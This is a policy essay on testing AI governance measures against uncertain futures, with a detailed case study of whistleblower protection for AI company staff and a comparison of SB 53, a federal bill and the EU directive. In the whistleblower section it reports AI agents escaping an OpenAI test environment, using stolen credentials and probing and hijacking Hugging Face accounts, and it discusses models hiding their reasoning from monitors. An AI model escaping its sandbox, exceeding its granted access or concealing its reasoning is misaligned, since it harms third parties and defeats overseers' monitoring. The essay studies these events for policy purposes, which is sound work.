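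The analysts first state what would count as failure, such as a cost above some limit or a regret above some level. They then run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, and separate the runs in which the plan succeeds from those in which it fails. Next they use a statistical search, known as scenario discovery, to find the combinations of assumptions that the failed runs share. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) describes this search as a way to identify a strategy's most critical vulnerabilities. The analysts then revise the plan to address those vulnerabilities and run the model again.

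Planners in Sacramento, California, for example, tested their 2016 regional transport plan against 10,000 simulated futures, which differed in fuel prices, vehicle efficiency and how people chose to travel. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) uses the method to find a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies that would hold up across many possible futures.

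RDM differs from a ranking because the analyst revises the options after testing them. An analyst who started with a plan to encourage open release would find that it fails if either misuse or loss of control materialises. An obvious fix would be to add tests before each stage of release, so the analyst might arrive at the staged policy without having listed it at the start.

The revised plan is often adaptive, meaning it specifies what officials should watch for and what they should do if they see it. For example, the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that officials revisit any plan that assumes slow progress once AI systems can independently complete software projects that last several weeks, or once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

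RDM also changes what people argue about. It produces statements such as "this plan fails if fuel is cheap and the population grows quickly", which people can accept while disagreeing about how likely cheap fuel is. The 59 per cent threshold in the release example is a simple result of the same kind.

The method usually aims for a plan that does well enough across a wide range of futures, which philosophers call robust satisficing. This is not obviously the right aim, since "well enough" and "wide range" can each mean several things. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) use arguments from decision theory and voting theory to choose between versions of robust satisficing.

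The main obstacle to using RDM for AI policy is a more practical one, the lack of good models. RDM can handle disagreement about which model is right, but it needs at least a few worth running. Economists and climate scientists have spent decades building theirs. Nobody has a comparable model of how a whistleblower law changes what happens inside an AI company, and a legislator would learn very little from a bad model, even after ten thousand runs.

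### What analysts have applied to AI

Most of the work so far consists of proposals. *Rebooting AI Governance*, an online essay, argues that methods for deep uncertainty suit AI because society and the technology shape each other. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues for robust policies rather than testing them. It recommends that the United States give priority to measures that avoid strategic disaster whatever course advanced AI takes.

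Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, comes closer to a method. He or she presents RDM as an alternative to planning from contested forecasts, which the paper says leads to gridlock when people disagree about the forecast and to overconfidence when they agree on a wrong one. The paper also observes that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and say little about how companies, cloud providers and governments would respond together if prevention failed.

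Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations could file impressive plans they do not intend to carry out, or lobby to keep awkward scenarios out of the library. The paper gives a reason to use RDM on AI and describes an institution that could do so, but it contains no simulation and therefore no results.

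The closest thing to a completed test is *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, a pilot study from August 2026 that Mengesha led. It covers what governments need to be able to do in a crisis, such as shut down a deployed system or coordinate with allies. The researchers assembled 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyberattacks. They identified 65 capabilities but only had time to rate 13 of them themselves, each at most twice.

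The researchers then applied several decision rules to the same ratings. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. This is encouraging because it suggests that a government could start with these capabilities before deciding how much risk to accept. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop the crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4 per cent of scenarios, whereas containing deployed systems qualified in 32 per cent. The researchers rightly treat the ranking as tentative, since it rests on so few ratings.

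The study also uses the term "no-regret" more loosely than a legislator should. A capability scores a point for each scenario in which it is at least moderately effective and its side effects are no worse than moderate, so it can rank first without helping in every scenario. None of the four scenario classes treats AI as an ordinary technology, so the study cannot show that a capability would be worth its cost in a world without a crisis.

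*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) simulates how policies would affect harms from AI in the media, including political manipulation. Members of the public had proposed 31 actions against manipulation, which can be combined in just over 2 billion ways. A search algorithm tried packages of these actions. For each package, a language model rewrote short stories about the harm as if the package were in force, and a model adjusted to match the public's ratings scored how severe and widespread the harm now seemed. The researchers combined these scores with the actions' cost and popularity in a weighted total.

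The results depended heavily on the weights. The search selected only a few cheap and popular actions when the three components counted equally, but many actions when reducing harm counted most. Barnett and colleagues note that they measure perceived harm reduction, since no real policy was tried. Their method also looks for the best package against one harm at a time, so it does not show whether that package would do damage if the main danger were something else.

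According to Girven, a team at RAND has run 52 two-hour exercises, each based on one of nine crises involving artificial general intelligence. The exercises show how officials and company leaders might respond under pressure. They can reveal problems such as a missing legal power, but they do not score any measure.

In all these projects, the number of scenarios grows quickly as variables are added. Convergence Analysis, a research group, cites a study of EU competition law whose five variables gave 486 combinations, and another study whose 14 variables gave 15,116,544. The competition-law study examined its variables one at a time, which made the work manageable but hid any combined effects. The larger study used expert forecasts to reduce its combinations to four scenarios, although scenario planning was supposed to avoid relying on forecasts. A table with a column for each of four risks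 can also miss combined effects, because misuse and concentration of power could occur together, and a measure's effect might not be the sum of its two scores.

### Scenario scrutiny

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, recommends a test that needs no software. People who propose a policy write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each point in the story, they have to answer the question "what happens next, and is the world in equilibrium?" Equilibrium means that everybody in the story has already taken the actions that best serve their interests, so no company or government behaves well for no reason.

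Many proposals are hard to put into such a story. Some are what the group calls applause lights, appeals to values that nobody opposes. A supporter of "democratic, multinational" AI development may find, when trying to describe who does what, that the proposal contains no plan. Other proposals depend on something that does not exist yet. The group wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause early in a scenario, but realised that the technology to verify such an agreement was largely missing, so it went back and added a crash programme to develop it.

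Liability, the rule that a company must pay for the harm its products cause, is a useful example. In the *AI 2027* story, an American company called OpenBrain uses a system called Agent-4 to speed up its research fiftyfold and is unsure whether the system shares its aims. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it carries on, but it loses its lead if it stops. A liability law might have prevented some risky products earlier, but it has little bearing on this decision, because the executives already have much larger things to fear than a lawsuit, and a lawsuit may never reach court.

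This doesn't show that liability is a bad policy. The group concedes that the law looks much better if the main danger is misuse, because courts could still make OpenBrain pay, and that liability might be worthwhile as part of a larger package. In the terms of the release table, the story gives a reason to put liability's benefit under loss of control close to zero, but no evidence for the other three columns.

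The AI Futures Project says that anchoring on one scenario is perhaps the biggest risk of its scenario-writing method. Even the best guess about the future may be unlikely, and people tend to overestimate how likely something is once they have imagined it in detail. The project therefore advises writing several scenarios with different starting points and proposing policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds. For a policy that makes only a marginal difference, it suggests finding a scenario in which the difference matters and then asking how much one had to distort the story to get there.

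That last question is a good check on step three of the procedure. A policy's supporters can nearly always find some story in which it helps, so failing to find one is more informative than finding one. The AI Futures Project says that one such story is not enough to justify a policy.

### How a test goes wrong

The easiest way to get a favourable result is to choose scenarios that suit the measure. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* reports that 12 of the 15 scenarios in a set used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency concerned terrorism. A measure useful only against terrorism could have passed in 80 per cent of them. The choice of scenarios gave terrorism a heavy weight, even though nobody had assigned it a probability. To limit this problem, the pilot study chooses scenarios along axes declared in advance, such as whether anybody intended the harm, though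 it notes that a different team would have chosen different axes.

Sarma and colleagues warn against planning for comfortable futures because they seem probable. They say preparing for harder scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. The release example is an exception, because forbidding publication helps in two frightening scenarios but does real damage in the ordinary one.

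Analysts miss some costs for a simpler reason, which is that they count the ones they can see. Barnett and colleagues rated each action's cost to the organisation that had to carry it out, which is more than most studies do, but not its cost to everybody else. Costs also differ between scenarios. A power to inspect AI companies does fairly little harm if the government is honest, but could do great harm if the government wants to control its rivals. Subtracting the same figure from every column, as in the whistleblower example, hides this difference.

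A vague measure can pass almost any test, because people imagine a different version of it in each scenario. For misuse, they may picture staged release with strict tests that stop dangerous models, and for concentration of power, cheap tests that any small developer can pass. The scores 4, 2, 1 and 2 might then not describe any law a parliament could write. Assessors can avoid this by first drafting the main provisions, including who runs the tests and what happens to a model that fails, and then scoring that same draft in every column.

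Regret also has a weakness of its own, because it depends on which options are compared. In the version where staging scores −1 under concentration of power, comparing only staging and present practice gives largest regrets of 1 and 4, so staging is preferred. If encouraging open release is added as a third option, the largest regret rises to 7 for staging and 6 for present practice, so present practice is preferred. Encouraging release ranks last, with a largest regret of 12, but adding it reverses the order of the other two.

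An advocate could manipulate a minimax-regret ranking by adding an otherwise poor option that does very well in one scenario. The addition would not affect whether a measure counts as no-regret, which depends only on the measure and the baseline, or change the order of the existing options by expected value. Anyone who relies on minimax regret should repeat the calculation with each rival removed in turn, and exclude any that no government could carry out.

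## What whistleblower protection does under each risk

In the worked example, the whistleblower law did better than current practice in every scenario until analysts added a drawback they had overlooked. Whether a real law would do better in every scenario depends on whether employees of frontier developers know things that outsiders need to know, and on what happens after they speak up.

### How protection is supposed to work

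A whistleblower law prevents harm through a chain of events.

1. Somebody inside a company sees a danger before outsiders do, for example in test results that the company has not published.
2. That person considers what speaking might cost, such as a salary, shares or a career in a small industry.
3. The law lowers the expected cost enough for the person to speak.
4. The report reaches somebody who is able and willing to act on it.
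5. Managers who know that this could happen take more care from the start.

The law usually cannot stop a company from dismissing an employee. As LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains, it typically lets the employee sue or complain to an agency afterwards, seeking compensation or the job back. Suppose an employee would lose an amount L if the company retaliated, that the chance of retaliation is p, and that the chance of recovering everything through the courts is q. The expected loss from speaking is then

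p × L × (1 − q).

In a hypothetical case, an employee who has $2 million in shares and a 50 per cent chance of losing them by speaking out faces an expected loss of $1 million. A law that gives the employee a 40 per cent chance of recovering lost shares cuts the expected loss to $600,000. That reduction might persuade someone who was nearly ready to speak, but $600,000 is still a lot to risk for a warning that managers may ignore.

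An employee's chance of recovery depends on what they can prove. A dismissal is easy to prove, but the motive for it is not, and milder punishments are even harder to prove. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an anonymous AI employee who expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another knew of no government reporting channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. LawAI thinks a well-publicised new statute could encourage even some employees whom existing law already covers to come forward, because a law does little for people who have never heard of it.

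The effect on managers may be the largest benefit, but it is the hardest to observe, because nobody can count the tests that a company ran properly only because it feared a report. Some of this effect can occur without a regulator. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that AI companies respond to criticism partly because they fear their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", making it harder to keep and recruit talented people. He thinks such pressure has achieved remarkable results for modest effort, though he is campaigning for more of it.

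### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

AI whistleblower protection first attracted wide attention in 2024 because of the contracts OpenAI gave to departing employees. Employees had to either promise never to criticise the company, even on the basis of publicly known facts, or give up shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the value of his shares at nearly $2 million. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI apologised and promised to leave them out of future contracts.

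In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained, without revealing a particular hazard, that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be neglecting the problem. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

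OpenAI employees faced this difficulty when they filed a complaint the following month with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Because the SEC enforces American investment law, they had to present a worry about safety as securities fraud. They alleged that OpenAI had misled investors by failing to keep its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues point out that, on this reasoning, employees of a company that had made no safety commitments would have no protection. The complaint was still unresolved in June 2025.

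Publicity led OpenAI to change its contracts, but it did not give employees a secure way to report a danger. OpenAI said it does not "prohibit" disclosures to law enforcement agencies. Wilson and colleagues doubt that this is a promise not to punish employees who make them, and note that it does not appear to cover disclosures to Congress.

### Insiders who spoke out in 2026

Several people who spoke out in 2026 did so by resigning. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes two cases from February. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, warned that "the world is in peril" but did not say exactly why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI with an essay in *The New York Times* about its advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a widely shared warning that some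 AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed "pacing" AI research after Coxon resigned. His warning may have contributed, but it came only days after an alarming report on a cyberattack by OpenAI's systems, so nobody can isolate its effect. Resignations like these are also weak evidence about the value of protection, because people who have already given up their jobs have less to lose, and because all three offered mainly their own judgements, which a regulator cannot check as it could a concealed test result.

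The cyberattack is a better test. In July 2026 a group of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, escaped from an OpenAI testing environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated *New York Times* report, the executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say no extra safeguards followed. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

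Their warning changed nothing before the attack. In late October OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its new monitoring systems flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Detection is easier in a replay because engineers already know what they are looking for, but the result still suggests that the two employees had identified a fault that OpenAI could have fixed.

The most disputed case concerns three OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff can read it to see what a model is trying to do. The researchers worried that new designs would hide more of this reasoning. Balesni says he shared a proposal for keeping it readable with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety non-profit Redwood Research. He says he had OpenAI's permission to discuss the subject and removed the company's secrets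 first. Korbak worked with METR, a non-profit that had OpenAI's permission to investigate the Hugging Face attack and had hired Greenblatt to help.

After a news site published a story about the design of OpenAI's latest model, the company began looking for the source. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated *Wall Street Journal* report, says that security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three.

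OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to Korbak, the company objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

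The three then published an open letter asking OpenAI to keep its models open to monitoring and to honour its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI replied that it agreed about monitoring and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It described both as existing commitments, so the letter may not have changed its plans. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives also wrote to OpenAI, asking what the researchers had shared and why it justified dismissal, and requesting answers by 13 November.

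Outsiders cannot yet tell which account is right. They also cannot yet judge the case of a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of opposing a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. A whistleblower law alone would not settle such disputes, but it could give the employee a hearing at which the company had to produce its evidence. It might still have done little for Korbak and Balesni, because many statutes protect only reports to managers or officials, and their disputed contacts were with non-profits.

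### Where the chain breaks in each scenario

Employees have the greatest advantage over outsiders if the danger is loss of control, because the early signs may appear only in a company's internal tests. The two who wrote to OpenAI's executives knew of a weakness that no customer could have seen. By their account, the main problem was that the executives did not act, so protection from dismissal would have helped only by making it safer to go to someone else. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether current law would protect an employee who took such a warning to a government body. Executives also have more reason to respond properly to the first email if they know that staff can safely go to the government.

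But whistleblower laws cannot produce a warning about a problem that nobody inside the company has noticed or understood. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Months later an independent researcher in Germany, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and appeared to have probed the site for weaknesses as early as 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* quotes him as saying that catching this in May could have prevented the larger attack. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May event, but other researchers said the probing went beyond what the company's August report described.

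This limitation could become more serious as AI improves. Wilson and colleagues expect that human trainers may eventually be unable to detect deceptive behaviour reliably, and designs that hide a model's reasoning would make this worse. The three researchers' campaign therefore also matters for whistleblowing, because protecting staff achieves very little if they cannot see what a system is doing.

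Under concentration of power, the danger comes from people. Executives might secretly train a model to favour their own interests, or officials might ask a company to help them monitor political opponents. Customers are unlikely to discover such plans, but carrying them out takes engineers, some of whom will object. Whistleblower protection could therefore help a great deal, provided that the person who receives the report is not part of the plan. If the abuser controls the agency that takes reports, employees who use the official channel reveal to the abuser that they object, and would be worse off than if the channel did not exist. A second recipient, such as a legislative committee or a court, makes this less likely.

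Much of what builds power is also legal. Wiblin describes a leaked draft of a federal bill that he says Anthropic had circulated privately. In his reading, the bill would have made it very hard for the government to halt the training of a dangerous model and barred states from requiring safety reports. Companies may lawfully lobby for such a bill, so an employee who revealed the draft would not be reporting a crime. The employee would also struggle to describe the draft as a specific danger to public safety.

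How much whistleblower protection helps against misuse by outsiders depends on whether the model has been released, and how. LawAI gives the example of a company that learns from testing that users could get past a model's safeguards and obtain very effective help in making biological weapons. If the company decides to release the model anyway, an employee can warn the government while there is still time to act. After an open release, the employee knows no more than outsiders about how people use the model, and the company cannot recall the weights. A report could still prompt other precautions, such as closer checks on people who buy dangerous materials. If the company instead keeps the weights on its own servers, staff who monitor customers may continue to see misuse, and the company can act on what they find.

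Whistleblower protection helps least if AI is an ordinary technology. Biased hiring decisions and unsafe medical advice mostly come to light in the offices and hospitals that use a product, and a law that covers only frontier developers does not protect the people who work there. Developers' employees learn about some ordinary harms first, as the executive who raised child-safety concerns may have done. But many ordinary harms are already illegal, and California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, protects employees who report illegal conduct to the government or within their company. A new law would mainly add protection for warnings about serious dangers that break no law.

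### Evidence from fraud and aviation

Most of what researchers know about whistleblowing comes from corporate fraud. In the best-known study, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who had exposed alleged frauds at large American companies. They found that employees, journalists and industry regulators together exposed more of them than investors, auditors and the SEC, the groups one would expect to do so. Employees also came forward more readily where the law offered them a share of the money recovered.

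The finding that insiders know things auditors miss probably carries over to AI. It supports the idea that reports are useful. Wilson and colleagues share this view, citing earlier research showing that whistleblowing speeds up the detection and correction of problems more than external monitoring does. Neither finding shows how much misconduct a law prevents. A study of exposed frauds leaves out those that nobody discovered and those that managers never attempted. The number of reports is also hard to interpret, because it could rise after a new law as employees feel safer reporting, even while misconduct falls.

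Fraud is also easier to report than many safety concerns, because the law defines it and it leaves records that an investigator can check. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release is making a prediction, which could be wrong even if the employee is honest and well informed. Rewarding whistleblowers with a share of the fine also works poorly for such concerns, because a danger that breaks no law leads to no fine.

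The evidence from fraud applies most directly when a company misleads people about safety, for example by claiming to have run a test that it never ran. An official can check that claim without predicting what the model will do. Protection for people who report false statements is the part of a whistleblower law best supported by evidence from other industries.

Aviation is a closer comparison because its employees report physical dangers, although they can usually point to a detailed safety rule. American law forbids employers to punish them for these reports, and those who suffer retaliation have 90 days to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). John Barnett, who worked for Boeing, filed such a complaint. Wilson and colleagues report that OSHA's investigation took nearly four years and that he died by suicide another three years later, during his deposition.

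This case shows that an employee can have a legal right to protection and still be left in difficulty for years, though one case cannot show how long complaints usually take or how often they succeed. In the formula above, delay makes the eventual compensation worth less to someone who has no salary in the meantime. Delay would be a particular problem in AI, because a developer could release and replace several models before an agency decided a single complaint.

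Ten more Boeing employees came forward after another whistleblower, Joshua Dean, died. Wilson and colleagues say that each Boeing whistleblower had seen hazards without knowing about the others, so nobody could describe the whole problem. If they had all reported to one office, its staff might have noticed the pattern. A shared office could also help at an AI company, where a single odd test result may look trivial to the engineer who sees it.

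### The costs

Companies worry most that whistleblower protection would expose their secrets. LawAI agrees that an overly broad law would be harmful, because a company could obtain a competitor's model weights by hiring one of the competitor's employees and calling the transfer a disclosure. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. A public disclosure could also describe a dangerous capability in enough detail for criminals or foreign governments to reproduce it, which would make misuse more likely.

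Proposals usually protect confidential reports to the government but not publication. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act already gives immunity to people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to officials or lawyers in order to report a suspected violation of law. Wilson and colleagues add that employees can often describe a danger without revealing how a system works, since a worrying test result is not necessarily a trade secret. They know of few whistleblowers who have exposed trade secrets.

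This is persuasive for most test results but less so for a model's design, since a brief description might help a competitor. Even Anthropic, which recently agreed to give METR staff access much like its own employees have, told its staff not to share model architectures because of the risk of leaks. Companies also have reason to fear spies. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. A government office that collects reports from several developers would also be an attractive target.

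Confidential channels are also less useful when the government is the danger. Letting employees report only to a single official body protects secrets well and reduces the risk of misuse, but under concentration of power it may rule out the only safe way to report. Legislators can reduce this conflict by allowing several confidential recipients, though each additional recipient could also leak secrets.

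Some reports will be mistaken, and a few will be malicious. An employee who expects to lose a job for other reasons might make a report to look like a victim of retaliation. The proposed federal laws require a reasonable belief, which excludes invented claims but not honest errors, and these still take up investigators' time and may delay a good product. A company may also keep a careless employee for fear of a lawsuit. If OpenAI's account of the three dismissals is correct, a badly written law could have made it harder for the company to enforce sensible security rules.

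A subtler drawback is that companies may respond by telling their staff less. Executives could restrict test results to a few trusted people, avoid writing things down or limit contact with outside researchers. Staff would then know less about the problems the law relies on them to report. Companies have a reason to limit such secrecy, because researchers work more slowly when they cannot see each other's results, but nobody has measured how far companies would go.

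Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or to raise safety concerns. Whistleblower protection could make them less afraid to raise concerns, but it would help less with talking to outsiders if the rules on that remained unclear. Companies may be able to make some progress without any new law. Korbak wants them to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors.

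Finally, a report is useful only if the recipient can judge it, and many agencies have few people who understand frontier models. Such an agency may dismiss a sound warning, in which case the employee took a risk for nothing, or overreact to a weak one and hold up a harmless product. Acquiring the expertise to assess reports costs more than enacting whistleblower protection, which is inexpensive.

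### Whether the no-regret label is earned

A narrow whistleblower law would probably be worth having whichever risk materialises. It would protect employees and contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a serious danger or a false statement about safety, and who tell either their managers or an official in confidence. It would not delay products or require licences, and most of the burden would arise only when somebody makes a report. If AI causes only ordinary harms, there should be fewer serious dangers to report, so the burden should be modest, as long as the threshold is high enough to exclude routine disagreements about products.

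The claim still depends on three conditions. The law has to cover dangers that involve no breach of another law, since otherwise it adds little to current practice in California. Employees need a choice of recipients, at least one of them independent of the executive branch, or the law could do damage if the risk that materialises is concentration of power. The main recipient also needs enough staff to assess reports and keep them secret. As of November 2026, Congress had not passed the federal bill written for AI employees, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

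A law that also protected disclosures to the press or the public would be harder to defend as no-regret. It would help most when officials are complicit or refuse to listen, but it would also make leaks of dangerous detail more likely, which is a serious drawback if misuse is the main threat. Legislators could still reasonably prefer it as a robust measure.

The case for even the narrow law is plausible but unproven. It rests on reasoning about how the law would work, research on fraud, and a handful of AI cases, several of which involve disputed facts. Because the law could still lose its label if too many reports are mistaken, legislators should track how many reports are made, how many prove well founded and what they cost to investigate, and be ready to change the threshold.

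## How to write a whistleblower law for AI companies

Whether a whistleblower law is a no-regret policy depends largely on its definitions, because a few words in them can determine whether the person who found the problem has any protection.

Three texts show the main options. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) includes whistleblower rules for frontier developers. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792, with H.R.3460 as the House version) would set national rules. The European Union relies on its general whistleblower law, Directive 2019/1937, which member states write into national law. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied that directive to reports of breaches of the act.

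| | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees for breaches of law only | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work |
| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of law | Breaches of federal law, poor responses to serious dangers, and security lapses | Breaches of the AI Act |
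| Outside recipients | State attorney general and federal authorities | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress | National authorities and EU bodies; the public in some cases |
| What they must prove | The report contributed to the punishment | The same | They reported and then suffered harm |
| Main remedies | Court orders, legal fees and other state remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Set by each country |
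| Contracts | Companies may not block protected reports | Nobody can sign the rights away | Nobody can sign the rights away |

### Where the texts stand

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and its main protection still had its original wording in FindLaw's July 2026 copy of the California code. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to the committee that handles labour law. According to Legal 500, he tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, which any one senator can block, but the bill was still pending in early November.

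If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and somebody will have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. The change may not hurt the bill, since three of its six Senate sponsors are Democrats.

Congress could also weaken California's rules indirectly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a package of House bills would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Its main safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still waiting for a hearing in September. Even if SB 53's ban on retaliation survived, employees would have less to report under it, because companies would no longer have those state duties to breach.

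### Who the law covers

The narrowest option is to protect only people whose job is safety. They understand the risks best, so their reports should be better informed, and protecting fewer people leaves fewer who might misread a test or leak a secret. California's SB 53 takes this approach for dangers that break no law, protecting reports only if they come from employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a death caused by a model that its developer can no longer control. Other employees have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of any breach of law, including breaches of SB 53.

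It is unclear how many employees this leaves out. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a later analysis by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), says a court could read the law as protecting everyone who works on information security, or only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. An engineer who notices something alarming during other work would have to guess whether the law protects them before speaking up.

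Neither California law protects contractors. This is a serious omission, because developers often hire contractors to attack a model to find its weaknesses or to evaluate its safety. An earlier version of SB 53 did cover them, and LawAI called its coverage close to ideal. Later amendments removed contractors and cut the maximum fine for breaking SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

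The San Francisco Public Press argued in December 2025 that such changes had left a law that only appears to offer broad protection. That is fair for contractors, but some changes strengthened the bill. The version that LawAI reviewed covered only risks to more than 100 people, whereas the enacted law covers risks to more than 50. The enacted law also forbids contracts that block reports, while the earlier version mentioned only company rules and policies.

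SB 53 also applies to few employers, because it covers only frontier developers, which are those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to qualify in January 2026. The federal bill has no such threshold and would cover AI work at almost any business, although it excludes common products with AI built in, such as word processors. Its broader coverage would help more under the ordinary-technology scenario, but it would also give officials more reports to sort through.

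The federal bill explicitly covers former employees and former contractors. They need protection because a company can still punish them after they leave, for example by cancelling their shares or warning other employers about them. SB 53 does not mention former employees, so a court would have to decide whether "employee" includes them.

Outside evaluators are the hardest group to cover. They often work for a non-profit or specialist firm that has an agreement with the developer, so the developer does not pay them directly. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the federal bill would not protect these evaluators against the developer. The paper comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that helps insiders raise concerns, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. Both support the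 bill but want to amend it.

An evaluator might discover that a developer had published only its favourable test results, or had designed a test to make a model look less capable. The developer could respond by ending the evaluator's access or asking the evaluator's firm to send someone else. This gap in protection will matter more if companies follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees.

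Congress has faced this problem before with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at companies listed on the stock market. Gitau and colleagues say officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under the act, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress later added subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the act also protects employees of a listed company's contractors.

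Gitau and colleagues' proposed amendment would cover anyone who has access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or to safety information about it. This may be too broad, because thousands of business customers who try a product before its launch might qualify, although few of them know anything about the developer's safety work. Limiting the wording to people who test, audit or secure a system under such an agreement would cover evaluators without including every early customer.

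The EU directive protects the widest range of people of the three. It covers self-employed people, volunteers, job applicants, board members, and anyone working under a contractor or supplier. It also forbids retaliation against a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives. The Institute for Law & AI thinks SB 53's lack of protection for relatives could deter people from reporting in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

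### What they may report

A law can protect reports of illegal conduct, breaches of company policy, or serious dangers even if nobody has broken a rule. Illegal conduct is the easiest of these for courts to define, but a law that protects only reports of illegal conduct leaves out the many AI risks that no law yet covers.

A draft of the 2025 California report on frontier AI seemed to suggest protecting reports of lawful but risky conduct only where the conduct broke company policy. Bullock and Arnold (2025) objected in their comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, because the more a company promised, the more its employees could report. The Institute for Law & AI published the comments as Bullock and Arnold's own views.

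SB 53 has a milder version of this problem. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. Breaking the framework is therefore illegal, and any employee may report it. This gives whistleblowers a clear standard, but it also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. The law weakens that incentive by listing topics every framework must address and by protecting some reports of danger whatever the framework contains.

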